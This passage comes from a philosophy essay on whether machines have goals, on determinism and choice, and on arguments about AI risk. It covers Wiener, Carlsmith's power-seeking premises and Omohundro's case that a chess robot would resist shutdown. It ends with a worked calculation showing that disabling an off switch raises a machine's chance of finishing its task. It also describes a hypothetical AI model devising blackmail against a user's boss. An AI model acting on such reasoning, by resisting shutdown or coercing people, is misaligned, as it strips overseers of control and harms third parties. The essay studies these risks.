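The strongest challenge to the distinction between original and derived goals is a thought experiment in Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality". Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to sleep in a hibernation capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than 400 years. Your children and grandchildren will die long before then, and later descendants may not take much interest in you.

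You could build a fixed installation on a site with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if someone decided to put a freeway through the site. Or you could put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger. Dennett notes that the two designs correspond roughly to plants and animals.

Since you will be unconscious, the robot must make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete with other robots for energy and lubricants, or decide when to form alliances with them. It will set itself subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century to achieve, and some of its plans will be bad. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you and serve some other mission. But the robot exists because you wanted to survive, so on Searle's view it has only derived intentionality, and its planning and deciding are not real.

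Dennett then observes that people are in much the same position as the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living bodies as "survival machines" for their genes. Bodies exist because earlier bodies like them helped genes to last. If the robot's goals are merely derived because it exists to preserve you, then human goals are too, because human bodies exist to preserve genes. People can act against their genes' interests, for instance by using contraception, and the robot can likewise abandon you. Genes are also an odd source of goals, since they do not want or understand anything.

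Dennett accepts this result. He denies that anything, including people, has original intentionality, and thinks we should decide what people and machines want in the same way, by asking which goals make sense of their design and behaviour. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded that philosophers simply dismissed the comparison with survival machines. He says biologists dispute how much the facts behind the comparison matter, but not the facts themselves.

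The best reply on Searle's behalf is that genes did not give people goals in the way the sleeper gave the robot one. The sleeper had a purpose in mind and designed the robot to achieve it, whereas evolution had nothing in mind. A road sign gets its meaning from people who already mean something by it, and without them it would have no source of meaning. Natural selection produced creatures with desires, but it does not follow that those desires belong to natural selection rather than to the creatures.

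Dennett acknowledged that the robot has a foresighted designer and evolution does not, but he answered that selection can still favour a design for one reason rather than another. Hearts survived because they pump blood, not because they make a pleasant rhythm, so pumping blood is their function even though nobody intended it. One can accept this and still doubt that having a function is enough to make a thought mean something.

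Jaeger and Heylighen could reply by looking at how the robot works rather than at who made it. Genes are part of the cell, which itself makes the enzymes that copy and read them, so they are not an outside owner of the body. An organism's goals therefore come from its own organization, while the robot got its parts from a factory and its mission from you. If you died in the capsule, the robot could keep running, but an animal that stopped feeding itself would soon die.

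These replies identify real differences between the robot and a person. But in making them, Searle and Jaeger give up the idea that a goal cannot be a thing's own if it came from somewhere else, which people usually rely on when they say that a machine is only following its programming. Without that idea, pointing to the programmer does not settle the matter, so Searle has to argue that the robot is not conscious, and Jaeger has to argue that it is not alive.

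One can also accept Searle's distinction and still allow that some machines could have original intentionality. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle about the computers of the 1980s, but he told Dennett that an artefact might acquire original intentionality by learning, though it could not have it at the moment of its creation. Engineers assign functions to the parts they design, but Dretske thought that learning could give an internal state a function that nobody had assigned. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who also sided with Searle, objected that this requires a sharp line between the time when the machine is still learning what a state means and the time when it can get something wrong, and he asked what would mark the end of the learning period.

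### Pinker on the drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker is also unworried about a machine takeover, but he does not share Searle's or Jaeger's doubts about machine goals. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he explains purpose as a kind of control, in which a system acts on the world guided by the difference between how things are and a goal state. Good's missile and a thermostat both fit this description. Pinker denies only that an intelligent machine would have the purpose of taking over.

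He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In humans, intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection is competitive, but intelligence itself does not require that desire. A machine that people designed would therefore have no reason to enslave them unless somebody gave it one. He advises against building a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody could switch off.

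Heylighen agrees with Pinker that the desire for domination comes from natural selection. He adds that the market selects AI systems for usefulness, which makes them submissive and even sycophantic. But he disagrees with Pinker's view that intelligence and goals are separate, so that a very intelligent machine could in principle have almost any goal. Heylighen thinks that an intelligent system needs values to judge what is relevant, and that language models absorb human values from the same texts they get their knowledge from. If Pinker is right about this, intelligence alone won't keep a machine from having a terrible goal, and people have to rely on whoever sets its goals.

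Even if Pinker is right about where the human desire for power comes from, a machine might seek power for a different reason. Money, electricity and freedom from interference are useful for almost any task, so a machine with an ordinary goal might pursue them as a means, just as someone who does not care about money may still need it to fix the roof. Bostrom and others have developed this into an argument about what advanced AI would do. Heylighen rejects it, chiefly because he thinks no machine could compute its way through the endless possibilities that such open-ended aims involve. That objection is about the limits of computation and does not follow from Pinker's point about evolution.

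Pinker also considers machines that do harm by accident while pursuing a goal that people gave them. In one of his examples, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town to do it. He calls such stories self-refuting because they assume that people are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. He thinks they also assume that the machine is brilliant but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. He adds that choosing an action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

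The point about testing is sensible, though it depends on people doing the tests and on the tests revealing the problem. The point about conflicting goals is harder to defend, because a machine can only balance the goals it has. If its goals concern only the water level, it has no goal of keeping the town safe to weigh against them. The machine might understand that the residents do not want to drown and still have no reason to spare them, because being smart is different from wanting something, a distinction Pinker himself makes.

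### Steering without wanting

Searle may be right that computers feel no desires, and Jaeger and Heylighen may be right that nothing matters to a machine the way food matters to an animal. A machine could still be goal-directed in a more modest sense, if it steers toward an outcome and changes its actions when something would otherwise prevent that outcome. A homing missile does this and an irrigation timer does not, though neither is alive or conscious. People can find out whether an AI system does it only by examining how the system behaves when circumstances change.

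Heylighen does not rule out machines having goals of their own in his stronger sense. He warns that if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, natural selection might begin to act on them. The agents that made the most copies would spread, whether or not they were useful to anyone, and might compete with people for electricity. He thinks such agents could evolve intrinsic values that conflict with human ones, without anyone programming those values into them.

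He also accepts that an AI system without autonomous goals can do harm while serving a well-intentioned user. In one of his examples, a user who is about to lose their job asks an AI model for help. The model looks for incriminating information it could use to blackmail the user's boss into withdrawing the dismissal. Heylighen expects developers to be able to train models not to do anything so obviously wrong. But in the example, the model itself came up with blackmail as a way to achieve the user's goal of keeping the job.

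## Dennett's view that determinism does not rule out choice

Richard Wilson argued in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that robots have no choice because they are deterministic, an argument that would apply even to a living or conscious robot. In *Freedom Evolves*, published the same year, Dennett attacks an assumption behind this argument, that determinism makes everything inevitable. He thinks philosophers have often assumed this, and in the second chapter he tries to show that it is false.

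Dennett borrows his definition of determinism from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen: "There is at any instant exactly one physically possible future." The line appears in Book Excerptise's notes and extracts from *Freedom Evolves*. Dennett takes "inevitable" to mean "unavoidable", so he needs to show that things in a deterministic world can avoid other things.

### A world with one rule

Dennett begins with a toy world, the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It is a grid of square cells, each of which is either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At each tick of the clock, one rule settles the next state of every cell:

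- If exactly two of its neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, whatever it was before.
- Otherwise, the cell is off at the next tick.

These rules are the entire physics of the Life world. Someone chooses which cells are on at the start, and nobody intervenes after that. The same starting pattern always produces the same history, so Life is deterministic.

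Many small patterns do very little. A single cell on its own goes off at the next tick, because none of its neighbours are on. A two-by-two square never changes, and a row of three cells turns into a column of three and back again. But five cells in the right arrangement do this (O is on, a dot is off):

```
start      tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
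. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

After four ticks the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further to the right, and it will keep travelling until it runs into something. Life enthusiasts call it a glider. It is a pattern of cells turning on and off in place, much as a stadium wave is a pattern of people standing up and sitting down.

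Another pattern, the eater, stays where it is:

```
O O . .
O . O .
. . O .
. . O O
```

Every cell that is on here has two or three neighbours that are on, so it stays on. No empty cell around the pattern has exactly three, so no new cells come on. The eater is named for what it does to a glider that hits it at the right angle. In William Poundstone's description, which Dennett quotes and Book Excerptise also gives, cells come on between the two patterns and form a bridge. At the next tick the bridge dies of overcrowding, and part of each pattern disappears with it. The eater then returns to its original shape, but the other pattern usually can't, and a glider is gone within four ticks.

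People who design large Life patterns put this to use. The philosopher Helen Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, repeats one of Dennett's examples, in which a designer needs to stop a glider from hitting the remains of an earlier reaction. There is no room for an ordinary eater, so the designer uses two other small patterns. Designers have to think about gliders and eaters rather than single cells, because a grid a million cells on each side has 2 to the trillionth power possible starting patterns, far too many for anyone to find a good one by trial and error.

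Suppose a designer places a delicate pattern in the path of a glider and runs the world twice. In the first run, the glider hits the pattern and wrecks it. In the second, there is an eater between them, and the pattern survives. Both runs follow the same rule, and each run's starting arrangement determines everything that happens in it, but the pattern still survives the second run because the eater is there.

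An eater repairs itself after a glider hits it, but it does not detect the glider in advance or avoid it. Life patterns can, however, work as logic gates, and a designer can build a general-purpose computer from enough of them. A deterministic Life world could therefore contain a pattern that detects an approaching glider, calculates where it will hit, and responds in time.

### From avoiders to avoidability

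With this world in place, Dennett argues in five steps, which Steward sets out and which run roughly as follows:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders, things that avoid harm.
2. So avoidance happens in some deterministic worlds.
3. Whatever a thing avoids is avoidable, or "evitable".
4. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
5. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

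If determinism implied inevitability, everything would be inevitable in every deterministic world. A single deterministic world where something is avoidable is therefore enough to refute the implication, whether or not our own world is deterministic.

One obvious objection is that a Life pattern never avoids anything. Dennett gives this objection to an imaginary critic called Conrad, who says that real avoidance means changing something that was going to happen into something that doesn't happen. Nothing in the Game of Life does that. If the eater destroys the glider, the glider was going to be destroyed from the moment someone set up the grid.

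Dennett replies with the example of a baseball flying at your face, which misses because you see it and duck. He asks in what sense the ball was "going to" hit you. It was never really going to, because light from it reached your eyes and set off the system that evolution built into you for dodging such things. But it seems perverse to conclude that you didn't avoid the ball.

Nobody could meet Conrad's demand, even in a world without determinism. Suppose the laws of nature left open whether you would duck, and you ducked. The ball didn't hit you, so the hit was never going to happen, in the sense of being part of the actual future. But when people talk about preventing what was going to happen, they usually mean what would have happened if nobody had done anything about it. In that sense the ball was going to hit you, and you prevented it, which a fence post in the same spot would not have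 done.

### What the argument proves

Steward accepts Dennett's claim about avoiders for the sake of argument and examines his conclusion instead. She thinks that "not everything is inevitable" can mean two things, and that both meanings create problems for him.

On the simplest reading, the event that wasn't inevitable is the one you avoided. You avoided being hit by the baseball, so being hit was avoidable, so at least one thing was not inevitable. This is true, but you were never hit, and when incompatibilists say that everything in a deterministic world is inevitable, they mean everything that *does* happen. They would agree that events that never happened were not inevitable. Steward says that on this reading, Dennett's conclusion is too uncontroversial to be worth stating.

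To contradict the incompatibilists, Dennett needs to show that your ducking wasn't inevitable, rather than that the hit wasn't. Steward therefore adds two premises on his behalf. The first is that if you avoided being hit, you could have been hit. The second is that if you could have been hit, then what actually happened, your ducking, was not inevitable. An incompatibilist would certainly want to deny that conclusion.

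This argument seems to conflict with the definition of determinism it started from. If exactly one future was physically possible, and you ducked in it, it is unclear how you could have been hit. Dennett therefore needs a sense of "could" that fits with determinism.

### Austin's putt

In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, Christopher Taylor and Dennett (2010) look for that sense in a footnote about golf by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin describes missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it in different conditions. He also doesn't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try.

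Taylor and Dennett analyse such remarks using possible worlds, which are complete ways the universe might be over its whole history. On their analysis, "Austin could have holed the putt" means that he holes it in at least one world within some set, which they call X. Whether the remark is true depends on which worlds are in X.

On the *narrow* method, X contains only worlds that have the same laws of nature as ours and match it exactly at the moment before the putt. If determinism is true, these worlds also match ours ever after, so Austin misses in all of them and could not have holed the putt. On the *broad* method, X also contains worlds that differ from ours in small ways, such as a slightly lighter wind or a slightly looser grip. A decent golfer sinks a short putt in many of those worlds, so Austin could have holed it.

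Taylor and Dennett think that people normally use the broad method, and should. Dennett's example, which Steward repeats, is a steamship travelling at 20 knots. We say that it can do 25. If we used the narrow method, we would have to say that, with conditions exactly as they are, it can do only 20. Nothing could then ever do anything except what it is doing, and the word "can" would be useless.

Austin's footnote also conflicts with his insistence on precise conditions. He says that "further experiments may confirm my belief" that he could have holed the putt that time. But any further experiment takes place in slightly different conditions. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010) points out that such experiments would be meaningless on the narrow approach. If Austin sinks nine of the next ten putts from the same spot, that is good evidence about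 what he could have done only because the broad method counts similar cases.

Taylor and Dennett admit that logic alone cannot settle how similar the worlds must be, so this is a matter of judgement. If Austin is a hopeless golfer and X includes worlds in which he has had years of lessons, then it is true that he could have holed the putt, but not in the sense people usually mean. So claims about what someone could have done can be vague, and two people may disagree about such a claim because they have different variations in mind.

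Philosophical Disquisitions also argues against the narrow method by considering what anyone would gain if determinism were false. It supposes that exactly the same conditions could lead to either of two futures. The person's psychology would be the same in both, so it could not explain why one of them came about, and whatever does explain it seems irrelevant to praise or blame. This is awkward for someone who thinks that people have free will because determinism is false, but less so for someone who thinks that nobody has free will either way.

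### Steward's second objection and what survives it

On the broad method, you could have been hit by the baseball, since you are hit in a nearby world where you blinked at the wrong moment. Dennett concludes that your ducking was not inevitable. Steward objects that if "could" has a broad and a narrow sense, so does "inevitable", because calling an outcome inevitable roughly means that nothing else could have happened. Determinism therefore still makes your ducking inevitable in the narrow sense, though not in the broad one.

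Dennett's character Conrad objects that there must be *some* sense in which everything in a deterministic world is inevitable, and Dennett replies as though that sense were hard to find. Steward thinks it is easy to find, because if there is exactly one physically possible future, every other future is physically impossible.

Dennett tries to block this by asking who is doing the avoiding. He argues that an outcome can't be unavoidable by the universe, because the universe isn't an agent with an interest in avoiding anything. Nor are outcomes unavoidable by anybody, since some agents are good at avoiding things. Steward answers that a word's origin doesn't fix its meaning. "Impossible" comes from a verb meaning "to be able", yet people use it when nobody is trying to do anything. They can likewise say that events in the Game of Life were bound to go as they did without having any avoider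 in mind.

She also doubts that the broad sense offers much comfort. Someone who fears that determinism takes away freedom wants to know what he could have done in his actual situation, but Dennett tells him what might have happened in a slightly different one.

Steward seems right that Dennett has shown less than his slogan suggests, but the broad sense matters for some of the conclusions people draw from determinism. One is that there is no point in building a wall because a flood is inevitable. That is fatalism, which determinism doesn't imply. The claim that a criminal is not to blame because his act was inevitable may need only the narrow sense, and Dennett's argument is much less effective against it.

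Steward agrees with Dennett that the narrow method is the wrong way to judge ordinary claims about what people could have done, but she thinks the broad method is wrong too. Suppose she took a wrong turn and says afterwards, "I could have turned left at that junction." To check this, she thinks back to the junction. There was no sign forbidding a left turn, and nobody was holding a gun to her head. She considers only the actual world at that moment.

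Austin's putt is harder, because people often add an "if". Suppose a duck quacked just as he swung. We can ask whether he *would* have holed the putt if the duck had kept quiet, or whether he *might* have, and imagining worlds with a quiet duck can help us answer. But when we say "he *could* have holed it if the duck hadn't quacked", we are making a different claim, that he had the ability to hole it. A complete beginner might have holed the putt by luck, without that ability. Asking what Austin could have done in those other worlds doesn't help either. If we need other worlds to find out what he could have done in this one, we will need still more to find out what he could have done in those, and so on without end.

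On Steward's account, "Austin could have holed that putt" means that Austin had an ability at the time that made success likely. If he was a good golfer on good form, the putt was short and the wind was light, the claim is true even though he missed. Adding "given conditions as they precisely were" doesn't make it false. If the phrase only draws attention to the facts of the case, the claim is still true. Otherwise, it is being used to ask what would have happened if things had been exactly as they were. She thinks that makes no sense as a question about alternatives, because things were exactly as they were.

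She therefore accepts Dennett's confidence in our everyday judgements about what people can do and could have done, but rejects his attempt to reconcile them with determinism. Without the broad method, she thinks, it is a contradiction to say that only one future was physically possible and that an avoided fate could have come about. We can call what an eater does avoidance, but then we can't infer that the fate it avoided was ever possible. If we instead insist that real avoidance requires real alternatives, nothing in the Game of Life really avoids anything. She regards this as largely a choice of terminology. She concludes that our world, unlike Life, contains alternative possibilities, and that we would need a very good reason to believe it is deterministic.

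Her account of ability may be more compatible with determinism than she allows. Austin could have holed the putt because of his skill, his form, the length of the putt and the light wind, and none of these obviously depends on whether the laws of nature leave the future open. A ship's engine likewise has the same power either way. But she acknowledges that she says little about opportunities, such as the chance to turn left at the junction, and it is more natural to think determinism threatens those.

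### Two chess programs

People need the word "could" to describe deterministic machines, whatever the right analysis of the word turns out to be. Taylor and Dennett illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two chess programs play each other repeatedly on the same computer. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes part of it. The programs can draw on a pseudo-random number generator, which is code that produces digits that look random, so they play a different game each time. But the generator is deterministic too. Whenever the computer restarts, it produces the same digits in the same order, and the programs play exactly the same series of games.

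Suppose the programs, A and B, each have a chance in the twelfth game to castle, a special move that brings the king to safety behind a rook, and neither does. Could they have castled?

One way to find out would be to restart the computer and watch the twelfth game again. Again, neither program would castle, even if we repeated the experiment a thousand times. This is the narrow method. It gives the same answer for both programs, and we learn nothing from it that we didn't know after watching the game once.

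Someone who wants to understand the programs will look at other games instead, or start the generator with a different digit. Suppose that A often castles in positions much like the one it faced in game twelve. In that game it rated castling and a pawn move equally, and the next digit from the generator happened to select the pawn move. B never castles, because its programmer left castling out of its list of moves. It is then true and informative to say that A could have castled, since castling is among the moves A can make and it came close to making it. B could not have castled, although the rules of chess would have allowed it.

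The difference matters to anyone who wants to improve the programs. A may need a small change in how it rates king safety, but B needs new code. A programmer who refused to say that A could have castled, on the grounds that the computer is deterministic, would need another way to state the same fact.

Random events would not change any of this. Information Philosopher objects that a computer with access to real quantum randomness would not repeat its games after a restart. That is true, but A would still be able to castle and B still wouldn't. Taylor and Dennett say that indeterminism "adds nothing in the way of worthwhile possibilities, opportunities, or competences". The site's objection is stronger where secrecy matters, because an opponent who worked out how A's pseudo-random generator works could predict its digits, and therefore how A would break ties. A would then be easier to beat,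 though it would have just as many moves to choose from.

The chess programs also bear on the worry that in a deterministic world only the distant past makes a difference. Suppose A beats B in almost every game. The state of the computer when someone switched it on would have led to those results, but this doesn't explain why A keeps winning. For that we need to know what A does better than B.

Taylor and Dennett trace the worry to a confusion between two kinds of causal claim. When we say that Betty's tripping Arthur caused him to fall, we may mean that the trip was *necessary* (he wouldn't have fallen without it) or that it was *sufficient* (once she had tripped him, he was certain to fall). Determinism is only about what is sufficient. If it is true, the state of the universe just after the big bang was sufficient for Lee Harvey Oswald to kill President Kennedy in 1963. But as Philosophical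 Disquisitions explains, that exact state was not necessary, since Kennedy could have been assassinated even if the early universe had been different. Someone who asks why Kennedy died, or who was responsible, wants to hear about Oswald and his rifle.

This is good advice about explanation, but it won't satisfy an incompatibilist who thinks that people are responsible only if they are the ultimate source of what they do. On that view, the existence of sufficient conditions for the assassination before Oswald was born threatens his responsibility, however useless those conditions are for explaining what he did.

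### Circuits and choices

The blog Computational Complexity (2005) published an answer by David McAllester, an AI professor, to a reader's question about free will and computation. McAllester says it is fair to describe a chess program as considering options and evaluating their consequences. He thinks the situation of a person who has to choose between two options and hasn't decided yet "seems no different" from that of a chess computer that hasn't finished its calculation.

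In this modest sense, a deterministic program has options, which are the moves it is still comparing. Which move it plays depends on the comparison. Wilson's phrase "automatic outcome" also fits the program, but it omits that the program reaches the outcome by comparing alternatives.

List makes the bolder claim that a system can be deterministic at the level of its circuits and still have more than one future open to it at the level of its choices. His argument depends on the fact that we can describe the same machine in more or less detail. A detailed description of a computer gives the state of every circuit, while a less detailed one might be that the machine is planning a route or weighing up a trade. A huge number of different circuit states may fit the less detailed description.

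A toy car might have just four internal states. In states 1 and 2 it is approaching a junction, in state 3 it is turning left, and in state 4 it is turning right. State 1 always leads to 3 and state 2 always leads to 4, so the car is deterministic at the level of these states. At the level of driving, we can say only that the car is approaching the junction, and from there it may turn left or right. According to List, what is possible at a given level depends on the system's state *at that level*, so the car has two possible futures at the level of driving but only one at the level beneath.

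An incompatibilist can object that the second future appears only because the description leaves something out. The toy car is in either state 1 or state 2. If it is in state 1, it will turn left, and describing it as "approaching the junction" doesn't make it able to turn right. Similarly, a face-down card might be any unseen card as far as the players know, even though it is already the queen of hearts.

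List would reply that the coarse description is more than a vague version of the fine one. Economists explain what shoppers do by saying that they had several options, compared them, and chose one. If we replaced that explanation with one about the particles in the shoppers' bodies, we would no longer understand what was going on. List thinks that if the best way to explain a system is to say that it has several options, we have good reason to believe that it does. A better explanation of the card, by contrast, would remove the players' ignorance about it.

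This argument is more persuasive the more one trusts our best explanations to show what is real. It also doesn't distinguish choice from chance. A roulette wheel described as "spinning" has many possible results, but it doesn't choose any of them. To distinguish them, List needs his other conditions, above all the requirement that explaining the system as something that makes choices must be clearly better than explaining it in any other way.

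Dennett has not always thought that free will requires alternatives. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he used the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the authorities asked him to take back his criticism of the Church. Dennett points out that we still regard Luther's stand as a free choice. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. If Dennett was right about Luther, Steward could be right about alternatives without refuting Dennett's belief that freedom and determinism are compatible.

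### The bullet and the guided missile

Determinism also worries people because it seems to leave them under the control of something else. Why Evolution Is True, a blog critical of Dennett's view, describes the considerations that lead someone to one decision or another as "neural coercion" in *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (2020). Dennett answers that causing something is different from controlling it. He draws this distinction, and mentions remote control and ballistic trajectories, in the abstract of *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019), a lecture at Amherst College.

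Physical causes determine the path of a remote-controlled missile as completely as they determine the path of a bullet, but an operator can control the missile in flight. A shooter controls where a bullet will go only until it leaves the barrel. After that, its trajectory is ballistic, which means that gravity and the air cause every bend in its path, and the shooter can't redirect it if a child runs in front of the target. The missile's operator can still turn it away, because the operator has an aim, gets information about how the flight is going, and can make corrections.

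A homing missile has this loop of detection and correction on board, so nobody on the ground needs to steer it. The laws of physics don't steer it either, since they have no target and don't correct the missile when it drifts off course. Similarly, the big bang may have led to what you had for breakfast, but it didn't steer you to it, because it has no means of detecting or correcting what you do.

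Dennett applies this to parents and children. In a conversation that Why Evolution Is True transcribes, he says that parents eventually have to launch their children, who are then "no longer guided missiles" but autonomous. The parents have caused much of what their children are like, but they no longer control what their children do.

He therefore thinks of free will as an ability to control oneself, which people can lose to others. In the abstract of his lecture, Dennett quotes Sam Harris, a well-known sceptic about free will, who said that a puppet is free "as long as he loves his strings". Dennett agrees, but adds that loving your strings involves protecting them from people who want to pull them. Protecting them requires some privacy, since someone who can read your thoughts can use them to manipulate you, but it doesn't require absolute unpredictability or indeterminism.

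An incompatibilist who wants people to be the ultimate source of their actions can accept the distinction between causing and controlling and still be dissatisfied with Dennett's view. Dennett replies that self-control is the only kind of free will worth wanting, but the bullet and missile examples don't show that wanting more is wrong.

### Deterministic machines

Wilson's description of a robot mentions its inputs as well as its current state. Determinism is therefore a weaker claim about a single machine than about a whole world. A world has nothing outside it, so if it is deterministic, its present state settles everything later. The present state of a homing missile doesn't settle where it will go, because that also depends on what its target aircraft does. The missile can turn left or right to follow the aircraft even if nothing inside the missile happens by chance.

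So a machine's being deterministic does not show that it has no options. A chess program may have a move in its repertoire, compare it with others, and play it in some games but not in others. To find out whether an AI system could have refused a harmful request, one would have to vary the request and the circumstances and see whether it ever refuses. Rerunning the system with the same inputs and the same random digits would only produce the same answer. Incompatibilists may say that such a system still had no alternative in the sense that matters for blame, but they need an argument for that, and it would apply equally to people if the world is deterministic.

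Determinism doesn't show that a bad outcome is bound to happen, either. Suppose a deterministic control program will overheat a boiler whenever two of its sensors fail together. An engineer who discovers this can add a safety valve, just as a Life designer can put an eater in the path of a glider. Determinism may even help her, because she can reproduce the fault as often as she likes while looking for its cause. She would be wrong to conclude that she can do nothing because the program's behaviour is fixed, since the outcome depends partly on what she does.

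Dennett's argument, if it works, removes one reason for saying that a machine can't have free will. It isn't evidence that any particular machine has it, and many machines would lack it for other reasons, as List thinks a chess computer does. An eater in the Game of Life survives collisions that would destroy most other patterns, but it consists of only seven cells and makes no choices.

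## The view that AI can be dangerous without a will

In the 1960 *Science* paper that provoked Samuel's reply, Wiener argued that machines may not leave people enough time to correct them. He was attacking the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, and the reassuring conclusion that people could always step in and change what the machine was doing. He allowed that people might be able to understand any machine they built "sooner or later", but if the machine finishes its work first, their criticism comes too late to help, just as a driver with slow reactions may see a wall and still hit it.

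### Wiener on speed and purpose

Some of Wiener's evidence came from checkers programs like Samuel's, which could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Wiener thought the makers of such programs no longer had "completely effective control" of them or understood the purpose of many of their moves.

He then imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. A war game needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules don't match what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including the country's survival. Suppose the game awards points for every enemy missile destroyed and takes none away for cities lost at home. A machine that learned to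 win this game might launch at the first alarm, without hating anyone, because the scoring rewarded it.

Wiener also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. Wiener drew attention to the time it takes to correct a careless order, whereas people usually tell the fable as a warning against giving one. The spell that stops the broom may well be in the master's library, but the boy could drown while looking for it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients fall over because they can't sense their body's position, even though their muscles work. An off switch, like those muscles, is of no use to people who lack the information to know when to use it.

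The machine doesn't have to be especially fast for this to happen. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production, six months' worth of unsaleable bottles have piled up, and he goes bankrupt. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Samuel's answer that machines have no will doesn't refute this conclusion, since the bottle factory has no will either.

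In these stories the trouble ends once someone finds the spell or closes the factory. Later writers added that a sufficiently capable machine might act to prevent people from stopping it.

### The modern argument

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) made versions of the modern argument widely known. Its main premises are roughly these:

1. People will build AI systems capable enough to gain and use a great deal of power.
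2. Some of these systems will be goal-directed.
3. Some of the goal-directed systems will have objectives that differ from what people want.
4. People will not correct or stop those systems in time.

If all four are true, the result could be very bad and perhaps permanent. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the most explicit versions of the argument, dividing it into six premises and giving each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith originally estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 in this way, and a year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%. So someone can take the argument seriously and still think it probably fails somewhere.

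In the first premise, Carlsmith uses "capable" for systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone, define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. In an online supplement, *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, they say that today's AI systems probably aren't conscious, though they grow less certain of this every year. They also guess that superhuman intelligence doesn't require consciousness, just as a robot arm works without the blood a human arm needs.

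Someone might reply that a machine will never do such things well without being conscious. If conscious machines are hard to build, this is a reason to doubt that capable machines are coming soon. It gives no reason to think that a capable machine would be safe.

The second premise requires agentic planning, which Carlsmith defines as making plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and carrying them out. This is stricter than the sense in which a homing missile is goal-directed, and he excludes thermostats and forest fires. Although the premise sounds more like a claim about minds, a system only has to do something close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans. It doesn't have to plan in any deeper sense. AlphaGo meets this standard, although its model covers only the Go board, and a deterministic system can meet it too. Searle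 could accept that AlphaGo qualifies without granting it any real desires.

Malice is what people most often read into the third premise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) considers whether AI systems might become malevolent or self-aware, or develop "volition", and turn on us. It answers that the concern is goals that do not fully capture what people want. One of its examples is a system told to reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco whatever the consequences. Retiming the traffic lights would help, but closing all the bridges from 5 to 10 every morning would help more. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives his version of Russell's gorilla example, in which people are driving gorillas towards extinction as a side effect of pursuing other things, such as profit, and not because anyone has set out to kill them.

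This premise also holds whether or not the objective is the machine's own. Samuel would be right that the traffic system's purpose came from people, since city officials gave it its objective, but the bridges would still be closed.

The fourth premise is partly about people, who may notice a problem too late, as Wiener feared, or may not want to solve it. Bengio points out that people who depend on an AI system's services might resist unplugging it, and that software is easy to copy, so shutting down one machine may not be enough. None of this depends on the machine's inner life. But the premise becomes much more alarming if the machine resists as well. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't *trying* to stay where it is. A machine that tried to stay switched on would seem to need something like an instinct for survival, and many people suspect that the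 argument assumes a will here without saying so.

### Why a chess robot would guard its off switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) claimed that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to make copies of itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He explained the resistance in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). A robot can't win any games of chess after somebody unplugs it, so if its objective is to win as many games as possible, preventing this is a useful step. This complicates the reassurance roboticists often give nervous onlookers, that they can always unplug the machine. Avoiding being unplugged is what philosophers call an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps to achieve something else.

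According to *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew easily understood this reasoning and could explain it to his friends, but some people at Omohundro's lectures stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him about it.

Suppose that a machine has the job of translating an archive overnight. If it keeps running, it will finish with probability 0.99. If somebody switches it off, it won't finish at all, and there is a 0.2 chance that somebody will. The machine can leave the switch alone or disable it. Its chances of finishing are:

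- with the switch working, 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.792
- with the switch disabled, 0.99

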